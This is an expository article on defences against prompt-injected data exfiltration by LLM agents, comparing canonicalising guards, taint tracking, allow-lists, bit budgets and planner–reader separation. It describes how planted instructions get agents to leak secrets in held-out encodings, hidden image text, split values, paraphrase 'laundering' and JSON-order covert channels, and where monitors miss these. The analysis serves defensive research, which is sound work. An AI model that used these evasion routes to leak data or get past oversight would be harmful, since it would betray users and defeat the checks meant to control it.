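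For layered text, the paper suggests decoding until nothing changes and scanning the result of every round. This is acceptable in a lookup that blocks on a match, because a false merge only causes a refusal. However, some transformations have no end point. Reversing a string twice restores it, so a loop that reverses until nothing changes never stops. A reversed string also has no marker to distinguish it from an ordinary one. A canonicaliser could choose whichever of the two orders comes first alphabetically, but it would then merge the amounts 125 and 521.

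The number of combinations also grows quickly. A filter with six decoders that allows up to three layers has to check as many as 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 readings of every string, and each extra reading of a short value makes a chance match more likely. An encoding that none of the six decoders handles would still get through. Letter substitution alone offers about 4 × 10²⁶ possible ciphers, one for each ordering of the alphabet, and the sender and receiver only have to agree on one.

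### Anticipated and held-out encodings

The same limit applies to filters that check outgoing messages for a protected value such as a password. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested two such filters on an agent that summarised a web page while holding a made-up secret. The agent's instructions allowed it to send the secret to only one host, but the page contained a planted instruction to send it elsewhere in a particular encoding. The tools only recorded the calls, so no data left the computer.

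The literal guard blocked a call to any other host if the call contained the exact secret. The canonicalising guard made the same check after removing separators and undoing reversal, hexadecimal and Base64. The table shows how often the secret leaked in 20 trials per encoding with gpt-4o, an older model.

| Encoding | No guard | Literal guard | Canonicalising guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 0% |
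| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| **All six anticipated forms** | **56.7%** | **50.0%** | **0%** |
| ROT13 (letters moved 13 places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar shift (letters moved 3 places) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All three held-out encodings** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** |

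The canonicalising guard stopped every leak in the anticipated forms, but Rahman and Kim call this close to a tautology because they had written its rules for those forms. They held out the last three encodings to test the guard on forms it had no rules for, and it stopped no leaks in those encodings.

The 33.3% is the average of one encoding at 100% and two at 0%, so it is a poor estimate of how often an unforeseen encoding would get through. The two at 0%, the Caesar shift and Base32, leaked nothing even without a guard. When Rahman and Kim asked gpt-4o directly to encode the secret, it always got the Caesar shift right but failed at Base32 in all ten attempts. The model could therefore write the Caesar shift, but the planted instruction didn't get it to do so. Newer models can probably write more encodings, so a guard like this could miss more.

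Rahman and Kim list several limits. Their agent took only one step, so they could not test splitting a secret across several calls, which they consider a likely way past the guard. They used one random-looking secret that never occurs in ordinary text, so the test could hardly produce false alarms. Success rates depended heavily on the wording of the planted instruction, and two runs of the same set-up produced 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials each.

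Instructions to the model had a weakness similar to that of the guard's rules. In a related test without encodings, an agent with an ordinary confidentiality policy leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials. With a policy that listed forbidden acts and also banned passing on the secret "in any form", it leaked in none of 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim removed the general phrase and kept the list, it leaked in 39 of 80 trials.

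Checking the incoming page worked better. A second model, told to look for instructions to pass on a secret, flagged all 30 pages that asked for a held-out encoding. The encoding disguised the secret in the outgoing call, but the request on the page was still readable. Rahman and Kim treat this result as an upper bound because the second model's prompt described the kind of attack it would see.

### A test with 24 payloads

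Instructions sent to an agent can also be encoded in unusual ways. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) put instructions inside a logo in an email signature, and one of the agent's tools extracted them as text. They made 24 payloads by combining three ways of storing the text in the image with eight ways of writing it.

A keyword scanner that examined the extracted text after Unicode normalisation let 15 of the 24 payloads through (62.5%), and a parser based on search patterns did no better. The missed payloads used harmless-sounding wording, Base64, split words, look-alike letters or invisible characters. Ordinary normalisation would not be expected to fix the last two. A scanner that also deleted invisible characters and applied Unicode's look-alike table would presumably have missed only nine payloads. Decoding Base64 and rejoining split words might have reduced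 the misses to three, the harmless-sounding instructions, which contained no keyword to match.

The defence that Yocam and colleagues propose runs in the software layer between the agent and its tools, and does not read the text. Whenever a tool extracts encoded or hidden content, the layer labels the result untrusted and records which conversation it entered. It then refuses critical calls from that conversation, such as sending an email or exporting passwords. None of the 24 payloads got through. The layer also signs each label with a key that the agents do not have, so an agent that passes the result on cannot forge a trusted label.

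The zero follows from the design, because the layer refuses those calls whatever the extracted text contains. For the same reason, it refused one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The task succeeded after an authorised approval cleared that number.

This protection also depends on a list, but the list contains decoding tools rather than encodings. When the researchers left a decoding tool off the list, the attack succeeded. An operator can realistically keep the list complete because the operator installs the tools. The evidence is thin because the test used one very small model, one logo and three legitimate tasks.

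### Split and calculated values

Some transformations produce a value that has no equal in the source, so even a canonicaliser with every possible decoder can't match it. Suppose the web page in the payment example gives the price as 1,041.67 pounds plus 20% tax. The assistant calculates 1,250.00, which appears nowhere on the page. If it pays in two instalments of 625, those amounts don't appear there either.

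If a guard stored the sums and differences of all the amounts on a page, most payments would match something. Forty different whole amounts between 1 and 100 form 780 pairs, whose sums and differences cover most of the numbers in that range. It is better to follow the calculation itself, which is possible if the assistant uses a calculator tool, but an amount that the model calculates by itself remains unmatched.

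A running total deals with split payments. If the user has approved at most 1,260 pounds for a payee, two payments of 625 stay within the limit and a third exceeds it. This works because amounts can be summed, but it doesn't work for a password split in two, because neither half matches the whole.

A filter can also limit how much suspicious data leaves. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each destination a budget of bits, which refills at a fixed rate. A Base64 string of n characters can carry at most 6n bits, so the monitor can deduct that amount from the budget without decoding the string.

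Budgets are more useful against bulk theft than against leaks of short values. The 14 digits of a British account number contain about 47 bits, which fit into eight Base64 characters. A budget strict enough to block eight characters would also block many ordinary messages. Metere points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so the aim is a low leakage rate rather than zero.

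### Paraphrase and semantic laundering

Language models often change the wording of a text while keeping its meaning. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call the resulting loss of security labels semantic laundering. In their example, a developer's note mentions a bug fix in "Project Titan", which is under a confidentiality agreement. One model rewrites the note without the project's name, and another shortens it to a remark about improved login security. A filter that searches for "Titan" finds nothing, and adding synonyms to the filter would not help, because the last version could describe almost any project.

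Their definition compares sets of labels. If T(t) is the set of restrictions on a text t, and φ is a rewriting of it, laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t),

that is, when the rewritten text has lost at least one restriction. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) had already used the term for something else, namely a system that accepts a poorly supported claim as an observation because a trusted tool returned it.

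Wu and Gong attach restrictions to the source of a text instead of its wording. A text derived from several sources gets the restrictions of all of them. This can restrict too much, since a derived remark about login security may reveal nothing confidential, but they accept that error as the safer one.

The test used 200 invented office scenarios, 160 of which broke a policy. A filter based on keyword rules caught 48% of the violations, including half of those that combined harmless-looking fields or pieced a secret together from fragments. The proposed system caught 96% of all violations. Its reported precision of 0.93 implies that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 permitted cases, while the keyword filter blocked none. The permitted cases were designed to resemble violations, so the system would probably block a smaller share of permitted cases in ordinary work.

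A source can also influence an action without passing on any content. For example, a web page might persuade the assistant to pay another supplier in the user's address book. The origin index would trace the account number to the address book and allow the payment, although the page determined who was paid.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing program that looks for such influence as well as for paraphrase. It first checks the tool call for a unique marker that it had added to the source, then for text shared with the source, then for similar meaning. If none of these links the two, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the source. On the paper's own benchmark, NeuroTaint found about 187 of the 200 cases of influence and wrongly reported influence in about 16 of the 200 others. It works from logs after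 the agent has acted, so it can explain a wrong payment but not prevent it.

An agent's long-term memory can cause the same loss over days or weeks. According to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent may rewrite something from a web page as a memory that looks like the user's preference, and later act on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that checking the wording of a retrieved memory cannot recover a source that the rewriting discarded. The program therefore has to store the source with the memory.

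### Checks that do not read the value

Several defences avoid the problem by never comparing the value with anything.

| Defence | What it relies on | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination allow-list | Where the message is going | Refuses legitimate new destinations | Data sent to an approved destination |
| Taint tracking from the source | Where the data came from | Restricts honest data from untrusted sources | Influence outside the recorded path |
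| Separating the secret from untrusted text | Which component holds the secret | Fails on tasks that need both together | Secrets that the reading component needs |

A destination allow-list blocks every message to an unapproved host, however the message is encoded. For payments, the equivalent is a list of approved payees. In Rahman and Kim's test, the allow-list reduced leaks to zero by construction. It is practical only if the legitimate destinations are known in advance, and the small experiment could not show how often that is true. A browsing assistant that fills in forms on any website could hardly use such a list. Metere adds that an approved destination can still receive data hidden in an ordinary-looking message.

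Taint tracking suits agents that need to send data to destinations not fixed in advance, but it requires access to the software around the model, which buyers of a finished product often lack.

Source tracking also penalises honest sources of low trust. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gave a coding assistant a false claim about the project's database. When the claim came through a trusted tool, it misled a memory system in every trial if the system looked only at the tool's trust level, and never if the system kept the label of the original untrusted source. But the same cap on trust in untrusted sources also made the assistant reject a true correction from the web.

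The third defence keeps the secret away from the component that reads untrusted text. Rahman and Kim built a simple version in which a planner writes the tool call without seeing the web page, and a reader summarises the page without access to the secret. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, none of 80 disguised requests for the secret succeeded, compared with 21.2% without a defence. The agent kept 90% of its usefulness, measured as the share of summaries of clean pages that named the main subjects.

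With only ten summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The task also suited the defence, because the planner could choose its action without using the page's contents. Paying a bill is harder, since the account number and amount are on the page. According to Rahman and Kim, the fuller CaMeL system loses much more of its usefulness on tasks that depend on such content. The paper also gives inconsistent results for the ordinary attacks, with no leaks in 100 trials in one place and one slip by the planner in another.

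Passwords are easier to keep away from language models than account numbers are. A payment program can hold the bank password and add it to the request after the guard has approved the payee and the amount, so no language model needs to receive it.

### What canonical forms still contribute

Defences that ignore the value still need canonical forms for other comparisons. For example, a destination allow-list should accept an approved host name written in capitals or with a final dot. Yocam and colleagues' software layer writes each label in a canonical form before signing it.

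A canonicaliser can destroy a hidden message in outgoing text without detecting it. Any choice between equivalent forms can carry information. For example, a JSON object with ten fields can list them in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode 21 bits. Sorting the fields removes that choice. Metere's monitor first runs a canonicaliser that sorts JSON fields, deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters. Later stages make similar changes to synonyms and phrasing, but these could alter the sender's meaning, whereas reordering fields should not.

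Rules for the common encodings also force attackers to use unusual ones, which are easier to notice. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, scores shell commands for signs of disguise, such as character codes and needless backslashes. It sends commands with a medium or high score to the user for approval, even if no rule matches the disguise. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and canonical text and raising an alert if normalisation removed control or invisible formatting characters. These alerts are most useful near program code, where such characters are rarer than in text copied from documents.

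Canonicalisation can also help a text classifier trained on examples. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-generated text, canonicalises each text before judging it. Its developers found this effective against disguises such as look-alike letters and invisible characters.

A classifier's training text should not necessarily go through the same conversion. *DeBERTa-ConPara* at first converted its training examples too, but this removed the disguised examples the classifier could have learned from. It now trains on raw text and canonicalises only the texts to be judged. The conversion deletes combining accents and invisible formatting characters, so it would damage Hindi or Persian text.

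Training a classifier on disguised text does not make it reliable on encodings absent from its training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a trained classifier scored 0.295 on families of encodings left out of its training, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The classifier therefore tended to rate ordinary text as more suspicious than encoded text.
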